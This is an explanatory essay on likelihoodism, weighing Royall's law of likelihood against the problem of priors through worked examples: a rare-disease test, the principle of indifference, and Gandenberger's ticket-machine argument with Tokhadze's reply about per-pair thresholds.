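Mayo quotes an example from Hacking in which an army captures an enemy tank with serial number 2,176, and the numbers start at 1. If the enemy made N tanks, and each was equally likely to be captured, the probability of capturing this one was 1/N, provided that N is at least 2,176. The best-supported hypothesis is therefore that there are exactly 2,176 tanks. Its likelihood ratio against the hypothesis that there are 3,000 is 3,000/2,176, or about 1.38. If a measurement has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit, a reading of 10.18 favours a true value of 10 over 11 by the same ratio. Hacking was not inclined to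 say that the support was the same in the two cases, and he concluded that the likelihood ratio wasn't an objective measure of anything.

Royall thought that a given likelihood ratio does mean the same in different cases. Chugg and colleagues quote a 1988 paper in which he and Steven Goodman wrote that a likelihood ratio has the same meaning in trials of different designs and sizes. In both of Hacking's cases, the data are 1.38 times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other. But this only restates the ratio, and Hacking was asking why the same ratio should amount to the same degree of support.

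A Bayesian can answer that the data multiply the odds by 1.38 in both cases, so they have the same effect on anyone's opinion. Likelihoodists can give this answer only where they accept that the hypotheses have prior odds, and they adopted likelihoods largely to cover the cases where they think there are none. Without priors, they could use the betting interpretation, on which a ratio of 1.38 means that a dollar bet against the weaker hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if it were true, has become $1.38. This gives the number a common unit, though a sceptic like Hacking could still ask why winnings should measure support.

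Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, agrees with Hacking about the problem and thinks it can be solved. Vieland compares the likelihood ratio to a thermometer marked in units of volume. The mercury's volume is related to temperature but isn't the same thing, because it also depends on pressure. Vieland argues that the strength of evidence likewise depends on more than one feature of the likelihoods, and that likelihoodists overlooked this because they compared only pairs of simple hypotheses.

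Vieland's example is a coin that may be fair or biased towards tails. After two heads in ten tosses, the likelihood ratio against the fair coin is 6.9 for a 0.2 chance of heads and 4.4 for a 0.1 chance. The ratios for all possible biases form a curve. The obvious summary of the curve, its highest point, can never favour the fair coin because it is never below 1. Vieland likens it to a thermometer whose mercury can't fall. The highest point can also drop when a second batch of tosses is added, even if that batch also favours bias. One head in ten gives a maximum of 39.7 and four heads in ten gives 1.2, but the two batches together give only 13.7.

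To find a better summary, Vieland lists how the strength of evidence ought to behave. It should grow with the number of tosses if the proportion of heads stays the same, though each extra toss should add less than the one before. As that proportion approaches a half, the evidence should shift from favoring bias to favoring fairness. The curve's highest point divided by the area under it behaves in all these ways, but neither quantity does by itself.

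The last requirement is open to question. Vieland says that after 100 tails in a row, one more tail hardly changes our sense of the evidence, since we are already quite positive that the coin isn't fair. But being positive is a matter of belief. A likelihoodist would say that the 101st tail is as good evidence as the first, and that it raises our confidence less only because our confidence is already so high.

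Vieland's measure also gives odd results. With one head in ten tosses, the likelihood ratios of the possible biases to the fair coin average 18.5. With five heads in ten they average 0.37, which favours the fair coin by 2.7 to 1. Vieland's measure is 4.3 in the first case and 5.4 in the second, so by this measure five heads are better evidence of fairness than one head is of bias. The area under the curve also changes if we describe the coin by its odds of heads instead of its chance of heads, and choosing between those scales is much like choosing a prior.

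Vieland doesn't claim to have proved this is the right measure, and says it may fail in more complicated problems. The proposal keeps the likelihoodist idea that all the evidence is in the likelihoods, but it abandons the strong form of the law, since the likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses would no longer measure the strength of the evidence.

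## Why does strong evidence not settle what to believe?

Even if the likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence perfectly, it isn't enough to determine what to believe. For this reason, Royall separated three questions that someone with new data might ask: how to interpret the data as evidence, what to believe now, and what to do. The likelihood ratio is enough to answer only the first. The second also requires a prior, and the third requires both a prior and a judgment of how good or bad the possible outcomes of each action would be.

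Mayo notes in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) that many statisticians and philosophers who are not likelihoodists accept this division, though she says only that it sounds sensible "at first". *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) applies the division to frequentist methods too. A very low p-value should make someone less inclined to believe the tested hypothesis, but it doesn't measure how strongly they should believe it.

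### A positive test for a rare disease

Tokhadze illustrates the three questions with a doctor who tests a patient, Eve, for a skin disease. The test is positive for 95 per cent of people with the disease and 5 per cent of people without it. Eve tests positive, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favour of the disease, well above Royall's benchmark of 8.

Now suppose that one person in 10,000 has the disease, and that the doctor knows nothing else that sets Eve apart from other people. If a million people took the test, 100 of them would have the disease, and 95 of those would test positive. The other 999,900 wouldn't have it, but 49,995 of them would also test positive. Only 95 of the 50,090 people with positive results would be ill, or about 0.2 per cent. Eve almost certainly doesn't have the disease, even though her positive result favours her having it by 19 to 1.

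The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one step. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by 19 gives 19 to 9,999. The same calculation works for any prevalence:

| People who have the disease | Probability that Eve has it after a positive test |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

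The evidence is equally strong in every row. At a prevalence of 5 per cent, the prior odds of 1 to 19 exactly cancel the likelihood ratio of 19, so Eve is as likely to be ill as healthy. If the disease is rarer than that, the doctor should be more confident that she is healthy than that she is ill. For a likelihood ratio of r, the break-even prior is 1/(1 + r), so however large the ratio is, some prior is low enough to outweigh it. The break-even prior is about 11 per cent for a ratio of 8 and 3 per cent for a ratio of 32.

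A doctor who tells Eve that she has a 95 per cent chance of being ill has mistaken the likelihood for the posterior. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this error the base rate fallacy. As the last row shows, the likelihood and the posterior are equal here only if Eve had an even chance of being ill before the test.

More evidence can make up for a low prior, but how much is enough depends on how low the prior is. In Sober's chapter *The probabilistic turn*, Susan has a prior probability of 0.001 of having tuberculosis and takes a test with a likelihood ratio of 48. One positive result raises her probability to about 4.6 per cent. If she tests positive again and the errors of the two tests are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 2,304 and her probability rises to about 70 per cent. Sober also puts the frequency of tuberculosis in Wisconsin at about 1 in 100,000.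 With that prior, two positive results would raise Susan's probability to only 2.3 per cent.

Bayesians often point out that people with different priors will converge on the same posteriors if they agree on the likelihoods, don't begin by ruling out the truth, and keep receiving evidence. Sober accepts the theorems that prove this but notes that they describe an infinite run of evidence. After any finite amount, people with different priors will still disagree, often dramatically.

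### Why action needs costs as well

Suppose the doctor has settled on a probability, p, that Eve is ill. Treating her will bring some benefit if she is ill and do some harm if she is healthy. On average, treatment does more good than harm if:

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

or, dividing through, if p/(1 − p) is greater than harm/benefit. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the odds that Eve is ill are 19 to 9,999, or about 1 to 526, so treatment is worthwhile only if the benefit to an ill person is more than 526 times the harm to a healthy one. At a prevalence of 1 in 10, the odds are 19 to 9, and treatment is worthwhile unless the harm is more than about twice the benefit.

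A doctor might therefore reasonably treat Eve even when she is almost certainly healthy, if the disease is dangerous and the treatment is a safe cream. The doctor might also reasonably refuse to treat her when she is probably ill, if the drug damages the liver. Tokhadze adds that a doctor can prescribe a harmless medicine without knowing the exact prior. So people can sometimes decide what to do before deciding what to believe. Some statisticians have proposed decision rules that use no prior, though even those rules require a measure of how bad each outcome would be.

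Frequentist tests have the same requirement. According to *A reckless guide to P-values*, rejecting a hypothesis whenever the p-value falls below a cut-off can be a good way to make decisions, but only if the researchers fixed the cut-off before they had the data and designed the experiment with a loss function. A loss function specifies how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When nobody can count the cases

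Likelihoodists accept the calculation for Eve because the prevalence of a disease is a fact about a population. In a passage of *Evidence and Evolution* that Titelbaum quotes, Sober accepts one other source of priors, a theory that rests on empirical data. Mendel's theory of inheritance implies that if both parents have the genotype Aa, their child has a one-half probability of having it too. If a test with the same error rates as Eve's indicates that the child has Aa, anyone who accepts Mendel's theory can put the probability at 95 per cent. Sober says that the prior of one half has whatever authority Mendel's theory has, so it is not just an "autobiographical comment" by the geneticist.

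General scientific theories rarely have priors of either kind. Sober imagines God choosing which theories to make true by drawing balls from an urn, each with a different theory written on it. If we knew what was in the urn, we would have objective priors for Darwin's theory or Einstein's. But we don't know, and nobody thinks theories become true in this way.

Earlier evidence can give us a prior for Susan, but it can't by itself give us one for Einstein's theory. Susan's prior came from learning that she lives in Wisconsin. Once we know how common tuberculosis is there, we can treat her as one resident among six million and need no earlier opinion about her. Einstein's theory also had earlier evidence, since it had explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before the eclipse of 1919. But the Mercury data only multiplied whatever odds an astronomer had already given the theory, and those odds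 came from somewhere too. If we keep going back, we arrive at what Bayesians call a first prior, which rests on no evidence. Sober finds it hard to understand how anyone could assign one.

The standard objection to likelihoodism is that likelihoodists have no advice about what to believe on most of the questions scientists care about. Evidence can guide belief only in combination with a prior, and likelihoodists accept priors only when frequencies or well-tested theories support them. Most scientific hypotheses have no such support. Tokhadze, who defends a form of likelihoodism, summarizes the critics' view as being that its methods "seem practically useless for science". The philosopher Greg Gandenberger has developed the objection into a formal argument against even the modest idea that a high enough likelihood ratio makes one hypothesis more believable than another.

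### Why not give every hypothesis the same chance?

Likelihoodists reject the principle of indifference, the principle that someone with no evidence favouring any member of a complete list of competing hypotheses should give them all the same probability. With equal priors, the posterior ratio equals the likelihood ratio, so accepting the principle would let likelihoodists move directly from evidence to belief.

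Tokhadze explains why with theories of quantum gravity, which try to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. Suppose that physicists are considering three of them, Q1, Q2 and Q3. No physicist thinks that these are the only possibilities, so a complete list must also include the catch-all hypothesis that all three are wrong. With four hypotheses on the list, the principle gives each a probability of 1/4. But there are other ways to draw up the list:

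| Options treated equally | Q1 | Q2 | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, Q2, Q3, none of these | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Q1, Q2, Q3, a new theory Q4, none of these | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| One of the three (shared equally among them), none of them | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Two versions of Q1, then Q2, Q3, none of these | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The physicists have run no experiments between rows, but the probability that all three theories are wrong ranges from 1/5 to 1/2. In the last row, Q1 has become twice as probable as Q2 only because someone noticed that it comes in two versions. The principle doesn't determine which list to use.

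The problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously, as the mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in the nineteenth century with a geometric paradox. A coin gives a simpler example. If we know nothing about its chance of heads, we might spread our probability evenly over all the chances from 0 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.5 that the coin favours heads. We know just as little about its chance of landing heads twice in a row. If we spread our probability evenly over that chance instead, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.75, because a coin favours heads exactly when its chance of two heads in a row is above 0.25.

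Objective Bayesians reply that difficulties in stating the principle don't show that any prior is as good as another. They hold that two people with the same information should always assign the same prior. They have developed more careful versions of the principle, such as one that applies it to the most finely divided list available. They can also say that some of the changes in the table are reasonable, since a physicist who thinks of a fourth theory has learned something about how many possibilities there are.

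That reply works best for dice and cards, where everyone can agree on the finest division. It doesn't help much with a catch-all hypothesis that includes theories nobody has thought of yet, because there is no finest division of an unknown set. Tokhadze reports that no proposal for objective priors has won general acceptance.

### Sober changes the subject

Sober thinks scientists should be Bayesians only where they can defend their priors and likelihoods empirically. In other cases, he writes, "you should change the subject": stop asking how strongly to believe a hypothesis and ask only which of the competing hypotheses the evidence favours. On this view, a doctor should tell a patient how probable it is that she is ill, but a physicist should say only that the eclipse photographs favour Einstein's theory over Newton's, not how probable either theory is.

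*The probabilistic turn* gives a reason for stopping there. Sober suggests that Bayesianism is a philosophy for individuals who want to know how confident to be, while likelihoodism is for the public world of science, which needs something that people with different priors can agree on. He doesn't deny that scientists are also individuals who need priors "to live their lives". He describes likelihoodism as an attenuated Bayesianism, with some parts removed, and thinks that Bayesian, likelihoodist and frequentist methods all have their place.

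In *Evidence and Evolution: A review*, the Bayesian statistician Christian Robert (2010) argues that Sober sets the wrong standard for priors because he mistakes what they are for. In his view, priors are reference measures that give a baseline for weighing the hypotheses. They don't express the truth about those hypotheses, so it makes little sense to demand empirical proof of the priors. Robert also doubts that likelihoodism is a separate school. He thinks that calibrating a likelihood so that its size means something results in either a Bayesian method or a frequentist one.

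Treating priors as reference measures is a fair defence of Bayesian model comparison. It helps less with deciding what to believe, because if a prior is only a baseline and not anyone's opinion, the posterior calculated from it isn't an opinion either. A physicist who learns that Einstein's theory has a posterior probability of 0.9 on some reference prior still has to decide whether to be 90 per cent confident in it.

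Titelbaum questions whether science needs the agreement that Sober wants to protect. Good scientists disagree about how to draw conclusions from experiments as much as they disagree about the conclusions, and it isn't obvious that a sound account of science must remove every such disagreement. He also answers the worry that people with subjective priors could switch to a more convenient prior when a result disappoints them. Someone who always updates by Bayes' theorem in effect keeps the same prior throughout, so a Bayesian can condemn the switch without claiming that the original prior was the only rational one.

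### Is the silence honest?

Suppose Eve lives on an island where nobody has ever counted cases of the disease, and the doctor has no idea whether it affects one islander in ten or one in 10,000. If her test result has a likelihood ratio of 19, the probability that she is ill is 68 per cent in the first case and 0.2 per cent in the second. By reporting only the ratio, the doctor tells Eve everything the test showed, and anyone who later surveys the island can use it to calculate her probability of being ill. If the doctor gave her a single probability now, he would be claiming knowledge he doesn't have, so declining to say what she should believe accurately reflects his ignorance.

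But people who have no frequencies to base a prior on aren't always ignorant. Suppose a rival to Einstein's theory says that gravity obeys his equations until the year 2100 and then reverses. Both theories give every observation so far the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The fact that gravity has never reversed before doesn't help, since both theories imply it. Physicists still favor Einstein's theory, even though they can't survey universes to get a prior.

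Sober could say that physicists are entitled as individuals to their confidence that gravity won't reverse in 2100, but that no public evidence favours Einstein's theory over the rival that says it will. The law of likelihood does imply that no such evidence favours it. But physicists share this confidence, unlike one person's hunch that an urn holds mostly white balls. They can also give a reason for it that others will recognise, which is that the reversal complicates the theory and explains nothing. Sober's division between private belief and public evidence has no obvious place for a judgement that is public but doesn't come from frequencies. A likelihoodist might answer that agreement proves little, and Titelbaum does allow that people may share priors because of a common biology and culture, without reason requiring them to. But then likelihoodists would have to treat the reversal of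 gravity in 2100 as a scientifically open question.

Tokhadze takes Sober to recommend suspending judgement wherever empirical priors are missing. On that reading, a biologist may say that the similarities between species strongly favour common ancestry over separate ancestry, but may not conclude that species probably share ancestors. This is scepticism about much of what science is supposed to have found out. Sober's "change the subject" can also be read more mildly, as giving no advice about belief. The biologist may then believe in common ancestry without contradicting anything Sober says, but Sober doesn't explain how to get from the evidence to that belief, except by using the kind of prior that likelihoodists wanted to keep out of science.

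## Can a single threshold turn likelihood ratios into comparative belief?

Likelihoodists who want to draw conclusions about belief could choose a threshold for the likelihood ratio. When the ratio in favour of A over B reaches the threshold, they would believe A over B, and otherwise they would make no judgement. This rule yields only comparative confidence, the judgement that one hypothesis is more probable than another. It assigns no probability to either hypothesis, so it provides less than Eve wanted from her doctor.

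Suppose the only evidence that someone acted violently on a particular occasion is that people of that kind often do. Most people feel a court shouldn't decide a case on that basis, but Sullivan (2019) argues that nothing in the traditional theories of proof, which rest on probability or belief, justifies excluding such evidence. Sullivan suggests instead that ideal fact-finding is a kind of likelihood reasoning.

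A threshold on the likelihood ratio is a poor rule for belief. Eve's positive test had a likelihood ratio of 19, so anyone who believed whatever a ratio above 10 favoured would believe that she was ill, though the odds against it were about 526 to 1. A threshold could still make sense for verdicts, because courts may have reasons of fairness to ignore how common a kind of behaviour is.

A likelihoodist can answer that the doctor did not need a threshold, because they knew how common the disease was, and that thresholds are meant for questions where no frequencies are known. To refute the rule, a critic would then need an example of such a question where it still clearly gives the wrong answer.

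### Gandenberger's argument

Greg Gandenberger, the critic who has done most to find such a threshold, is friendly to likelihoods. In *Evidential Meaning and Methods of Inference* (2012), he called Birnbaum's proof of the likelihood principle valid and its premises compelling. But he treated what data mean as evidence and which methods scientists should use as separate questions, and a proof about the first doesn't settle the second.

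Gandenberger (2015), in *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications*, describes three things people want from a method of evaluating hypotheses. The method should reflect what the data mean as evidence, directly guide belief or action, and avoid inputs that have no grounding in evidence. Frequentist methods violate the likelihood principle and so fail the first requirement. Likelihoodist methods meet it but give no direct guidance, and Bayesian methods give guidance by using priors. Gandenberger ends up favouring wider use of Bayesian methods, even though priors are difficult to specify.

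Gandenberger (2014), in *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, argues against the view that likelihoods alone can provide an adequate, self-contained methodology for science. He claims that such a methodology would have to include good norms of commitment, which are rules about what attitude to take to a hypothesis. He then sets out minimal requirements for such a norm and proves that no purely likelihood-based norm meets them. His 2016 paper, *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, extends the conclusion to action and to the campaign for statistical reform. He argues that there is no good way to get from likelihoodist assessments of evidence to beliefs or actions without using priors.

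The key principle is called "minimal comparative proportionalism". As Tokhadze quotes it from the 2016 paper, it holds that there is a single number r, greater than 1, such that for any hypotheses A and B, a rational person whose total evidence favours A over B by a factor of r or more puts more belief in A than in B, whether fully or only by some margin.

This is a weak requirement. The threshold r could be a million, and nothing follows about ratios below it. The person needn't believe A outright, only be more confident in A than in B. Because the evidence must include all the evidence they have, nobody can satisfy the condition by picking one favourable test and ignoring the rest.

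A likelihoodist about belief also has difficulty rejecting a single threshold. Under a purely likelihood-based norm, only the likelihoods may affect the verdict, so if a ratio of 500 is ever enough for believing one hypothesis over another, it must be enough for every pair with that ratio. The only way to avoid this while keeping the norm purely likelihood-based is to hold that no ratio is ever enough, as orthodox likelihoodists more or less do. Vieland describes the school's principal task as measuring evidence, in contrast to making decisions or rank-ordering beliefs. This position is consistent, but it concedes Gandenberger's point about guidance.

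### The ticket machine

Tokhadze presents a simple case like the one Gandenberger uses. An urn holds ten tickets, numbered 0 to 9, and a machine selects some, all or none of them. You want to know whether it selects each ticket at random with a 50 per cent chance, or follows a fixed rule and picks the same set every time. You switch it on, and it picks tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8.

Each of the ten tickets is either picked or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, and a random machine produces each with probability 1/1,024. The hypothesis that the machine always picks 0, 4, 6 and 8 gives this result a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,024 in favour of that hypothesis, which is 32 times Royall's benchmark for strong evidence. If the threshold r is 1,024 or less, you should now believe the hypothesis that the machine always picks these four tickets over the hypothesis that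 it picks at random.

That can't be right, because you knew before switching the machine on that some fixed rule would have a ratio of 1,024 over randomness. If the machine had picked 1, 2 and 7, the rule would have been "always 1, 2 and 7", and if it had picked nothing, "always nothing". The trick deck case is similar, but there Royall was defending a measure of evidence and made no claim about what to believe. Tokhadze stresses that the ticket machine is an objection to believing whatever the law of likelihood strongly favours, not to the law itself.

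Raising the threshold doesn't help, because somebody can always build a machine with more tickets. Every extra ticket doubles the ratio:

| Tickets in the urn | Ratio for the matching fixed rule after one draw |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion |

Three tickets are enough to reach Royall's lower benchmark of 8, and five are enough to reach the higher one of 32. For any threshold r, a machine with n tickets is a counterexample if 2ⁿ is at least r.

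Even a large r would not be safe in practice, because ordinary data have the same structure as the machine with forty tickets. Suppose a coin lands heads 35 times in 50 tosses. The hypothesis that it has a 0.7 chance of heads beats the hypothesis that it is fair by about 61 to 1, which is decent evidence of bias. Barnard's rival hypothesis, that these 50 tosses were bound to come out in exactly this order, beats the fair coin by 2⁵⁰ to 1, or more than a million billion to 1. Any threshold low enough to let you believe in the biased coin also makes you believe in the predetermined sequence. More tosses make this worse, because each one doubles the ratio for the predetermined sequence, while the ratio for the biased coin grows by about 9 per cent per toss on average.

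### What an unread serial number does

The threshold rule also goes wrong if the hypotheses contain irrelevant details. Suppose the ticket machine has a serial number that nobody has read and that has no effect on the draws. The hypothesis that the machine always picks 0, 4, 6 and 8 and that its serial number ends in 7 gives the first draw a probability of 1, so its ratio over randomness is still 1,024. With r at 1,000, you should believe this hypothesis over randomness under the rule.

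The same goes for a serial number ending in 0, 1, 2 or any other digit, so you are supposed to think each of these ten hypotheses more probable than randomness. The ten hypotheses and randomness exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and the probability of randomness must be below 1/11. If you use the last six digits, you get a million hypotheses, and the probability of randomness must be less than one in a million. After a single draw, and knowing nothing about the serial number, you would have to be nearly certain that the machine isn't random. If it then picks a different set on the second draw, all million hypotheses are false.

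Adding a detail to a hypothesis makes it less probable but leaves its likelihood unchanged if the detail has no bearing on the data. So "always 0, 4, 6 and 8, with a serial number ending in 7" should need about ten times as much evidence as "always 0, 4, 6 and 8", but a single threshold requires the same amount for both.

### One number for all pairs, or a number for each

Tokhadze replies that Gandenberger's principle runs together two different claims:

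- There is a number r such that, for every pair A and B, a ratio of r or more is enough to believe A over B.
- For every pair A and B, there is a number r such that a ratio of r or more is enough to believe A over B.

Tokhadze distinguishes a strong reading, on which a single threshold applies to every pair of hypotheses, from a weak reading, on which each pair has its own threshold. The weak reading can be true when the strong one is false, just as every lock can have a key that opens it without one key opening every lock. Tokhadze holds that the ticket machine refutes only the strong reading. On the weak reading, someone may use a threshold of 8 for one comparison and 5,000 for another. Tokhadze sees no reason for a likelihoodist to want one threshold for all contexts, and finds the idea implausible even apart from its paradoxes.

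For the machine, Tokhadze recommends a threshold above 1,024 and below 2²⁰. One draw is then not enough to decide between a fixed rule and randomness. If the second draw is a different set, no fixed rule can be true, so the evidence favors randomness. If the second draw is again 0, 4, 6 and 8, the ratio is 1,024 × 1,024 = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, which is above the threshold, so you should believe the fixed rule. Most people would reach the same verdict.

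A well-known puzzle about belief has the same structure. Suppose you believe anything whose probability is above 0.99. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, you should then believe of each ticket that it will lose, though you know one of them will win. If you raise the cut-off, a larger lottery brings the puzzle back. Tokhadze compares the reply to Gandenberger with Hannes Leitgeb's defence of cut-offs for belief, in which the cut-off depends on the context of reasoning, including the person's own degrees of belief.

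The reply is logically correct. If every pair can have its own r, no machine is a counterexample to the principle, however many tickets it has. But this leaves open how much guidance the principle still gives.

### Where the number comes from

By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, A ends up more probable than B exactly when the likelihood ratio is greater than P(B)/P(A), the prior odds of B to A. For example, if you initially thought A a tenth as probable as B, you need a likelihood ratio above 10. Anyone who gives both hypotheses a prior above zero therefore has a threshold that satisfies the weak reading, however odd their priors are, as Tokhadze points out in a footnote.

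The strong reading fails for the same reason. For any threshold r, someone can have a prior ratio below 1/r. If r is a million and you think A is one ten-millionth as probable as B, a likelihood ratio of a million in A's favor still leaves B ten times as probable as A.

The weak reading holds for everyone, so it doesn't rule anything out. Suppose Ann initially thinks A and B are equally plausible, and Ben thinks B is a billion times as plausible as A. They get evidence that favours A by a factor of 1,024. Ann now believes A over B, and Ben still believes B over A by about a million to one. Both obey the weak reading, since Ann's r for this pair is just above 1 and Ben's is just above a billion, so it gives neither of them a reason to change. Tokhadze accepts that the weak reading can't guide belief on its own, and says that r should be greater than the reciprocal of the person's estimate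 of the prior ratio.

In the case of the machine, the numbers come out as follows. Suppose that before the first draw you give randomness a probability of 1/2 and spread the other half evenly over the 1,024 fixed rules. Each rule gets 1/2,048. The first draw, 0, 4, 6 and 8, eliminates 1,023 of the rules. The two hypotheses still standing are:

Random: 1/2 × 1/1,024 = 1/2,048

Always 0, 4, 6 and 8: 1/2,048 × 1 = 1/2,048

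The likelihood ratio of 1,024 has raised the probability of the rule from 1/2,048 to 1/2, which only makes it as probable as randomness. A second identical draw would multiply the odds by 1,024 again, making the rule 1,024 times as probable as randomness. The threshold for this person is therefore exactly 1,024, the prior probability of randomness divided by that of the rule.

People with different opinions have different thresholds. The last row of this table is for someone who found a card reading "0, 4, 6, 8" in the machine's box and gives that rule a probability of one quarter, while still giving randomness one half.

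| Opinion before the first draw | Ratio the rule must exceed | Odds of rule to randomness after one draw | After two identical draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on randomness, half spread over all the rules | 1,024 | 1 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 99% on randomness, 1% spread over the rules | 101,376 | 1 to 99 | 10 to 1 |
| All but one in a million on randomness, the rest spread over the rules | about 1.02 billion | 1 to 999,999 | 1 to 977 |
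| Half on randomness, a quarter on this rule | 2 | 512 to 1 | 524,288 to 1 |

Tokhadze's recommended range suits the people in the top two rows. It is too lax for the person in the third row, who might be an auditor who has inspected thousands of these machines and hardly ever found one rigged. After two identical draws, the auditor should still think randomness 977 times as probable as the rule, and it would take a third to put the rule slightly ahead. The range is too strict for the person who found the card, who already has good reason to believe the rule after one draw. The draws and the likelihoods are the same for all four people.

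### Could a likelihoodist set the number some other way?

A likelihoodist might try to set the threshold without any opinion about the machine, for example by requiring a ratio greater than the number of fixed rules on the list. This gives a threshold of 1,024 here, which seems sensible, and it grows with the number of tickets, as it should.

But the threshold depends on which rival hypotheses you list. Suppose the machine could also alternate between two sets, picking 0, 4, 6 and 8 on odd-numbered draws and 1, 3, 5 and 9 on even-numbered ones. There are 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 such alternating rules. Adding them to the 1,024 constant rules makes 1,048,576, so a second identical draw only brings the likelihood ratio up to the threshold, and you would have to wait for a third. Whether you should wait depends on how seriously you take alternating machines, and you can't determine that from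 the draws. Counting the rivals equally amounts to the principle of indifference, which likelihoodists reject because its results change with the list.

The alternating rules also show that Tokhadze's range has to be supplemented with background opinion. Suppose the first draw is 0, 4, 6 and 8 and the second is 1, 3, 5 and 9. The rule that alternates between those two sets gives these draws a probability of 1, so its likelihood ratio over randomness is 1,048,576, the same as the constant rule's after two identical draws. The example excludes alternating machines by stipulating that a machine that isn't random must pick the same set each time. Real investigators have no such guarantee. To believe the constant rule after two identical draws but not an alternating rule after two different ones, they need a higher threshold for the alternating rule. They presumably want one because they find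 that rule less plausible to begin with.

They also cannot choose the thresholds for different pairs independently. Suppose a loaded machine picks each even-numbered ticket with a probability of 0.8 and each odd-numbered one with a probability of 0.2. You decide to believe the rule "always 0, 4, 6 and 8" over randomness only if the ratio is above 1,024, and the loaded machine over randomness only if the ratio is above 4. Below those figures, you will believe randomness over the rival. These two choices also fix your threshold for the rule against the loaded machine, even if you have not thought about that pair.

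To see why, suppose that some evidence favours the rule over randomness by 1,100, above your threshold of 1,024, and the loaded machine over randomness by 3.9, below your threshold of 4. You believe the rule over randomness and randomness over the loaded machine, so you should believe the rule over the loaded machine, which the evidence favours by 1,100/3.9, about 282. Now suppose the figures were 1,000 and 4.1. You believe the loaded machine over randomness and randomness over the rule, so you should believe the loaded machine over the rule, even though the evidence favours the rule by 1,000/4.1, about 244. Your threshold for this pair must therefore lie between 244 and 282. Using figures ever closer to 1,024 and 4 narrows this range to 1,024/4 = 256.

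Thresholds that fit together in this way are ratios between weights, one for each hypothesis. Here the weights are 1 for the rule, 256 for the loaded machine and 1,024 for randomness. Dividing each by their total, 1,281, gives probabilities of about 0.0008, 0.2 and 0.8, which form a prior over the three hypotheses. Anyone who uses these thresholds will reach the same comparative verdicts as a Bayesian who starts from that prior, whether or not they call it one.

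The argument assumes that you always believe one hypothesis over the other. If you instead suspend judgement over some range of likelihood ratios, your thresholds correspond to a range of prior ratios. For example, if you require a ratio of 2,000 to believe the rule over randomness and less than 200 to believe randomness over the rule, the prior ratios range from 1/2,000 to 1/200. Either way, the thresholds encode how the hypotheses compared before the evidence arrived.

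Gandenberger concluded that likelihoodists have no good way to guide belief without appealing to priors. Tokhadze shows that the argument from a single threshold doesn't defeat every threshold rule, but the rule that survives takes its threshold from a ratio of priors. Because that rule isn't purely likelihood-based, it is not a counterexample to Gandenberger's thesis as he put it in 2014. Tokhadze can still claim that a ratio of priors is easier to obtain than the priors themselves, and that scientists can sometimes estimate it on grounds that aren't merely personal.

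### "Some fixed rule"

The ticket machine is puzzling partly because the question changes. You wanted to know whether the machine was random or followed a fixed rule. The threshold rule compared randomness with one particular fixed rule, "always 0, 4, 6 and 8", which nobody had singled out before the draw.

The hypothesis you cared about, "some fixed rule", is composite because it is true if any one of the 1,024 rules is true. Tokhadze, like Gandenberger, sets composite hypotheses aside because their likelihoods depend on priors. Mayo complains in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* that keeping to simple hypotheses already narrows the account. Here, that restriction excludes the hypothesis the example started with.

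To give "some fixed rule" a likelihood, you have to say how probable each rule would be if the machine did follow one. Call these weights w₁, w₂ and so on, up to w₁₀₂₄, adding up to 1. The likelihood of "some fixed rule" is the weighted average of the likelihoods of its members. After the draw 0, 4, 6 and 8, one member has a likelihood of 1 and the rest have a likelihood of 0, so the average is just the weight of that one rule. Dividing by 1/1,024, the likelihood of randomness, gives:

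ratio of "some fixed rule" to randomness = 1,024 × (weight of the rule that matches the draw)

If the rules are weighted equally, each gets 1/1,024 and the likelihood ratio is 1. As you would expect, the first draw is then not evidence for or against the machine being random, but it does show which rule the machine follows if it follows one.

With unequal weights, the first draw can favour either "some fixed rule" or randomness. If you suspect that the operator likes even numbers, you might give "always 0, 4, 6 and 8" a weight of 1/4, and then drawing that set favours "some fixed rule" by 256 to 1. If you think the operator would hardly ever choose 1, 3, 5 and 9 and give that rule a weight of one in 100,000, drawing that set favours randomness by about 98 to 1. But no choice of weights guarantees that the first draw will favour "some fixed rule". A random machine produces every set with probability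 1/1,024, so the average ratio over its possible draws is the sum of all the weights, which is 1, and if some sets give a ratio above 1, others must give a ratio below 1.

Using the best-fitting rule instead of an average removes the need for weights, but it gives "some fixed rule" a likelihood of 1 whatever the machine picks, which brings back the ratio of 1,024 and the paradox. Another approach is to keep all the likelihoods without combining them. In *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, Halpern and Pucella study cases where a hypothesis has several possible likelihood functions and nobody knows which is appropriate. They start from the idea that evidence is a function from priors to posteriors, and discuss how to generalise it to such cases. If we keep every likelihood for "some fixed rule", its likelihood ratio against randomness after one draw could be anything from 0 to 1,024, so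 no threshold between those figures gives a definite answer.

A likelihoodist can compare "some fixed rule" with randomness without weighting the rules by ignoring which set came up and recording only whether the second draw matched the first. Every fixed rule gives a match a probability of 1, and a random machine gives it a probability of 1/1,024, so the ratio is 1,024 however the rules are weighted. This removes the priors from the likelihood of the composite hypothesis, but the threshold for belief still depends on priors. An auditor who thinks that one machine in a million follows a fixed rule should still think, after seeing a match, that the odds are about 977 to 1 that the machine is random.

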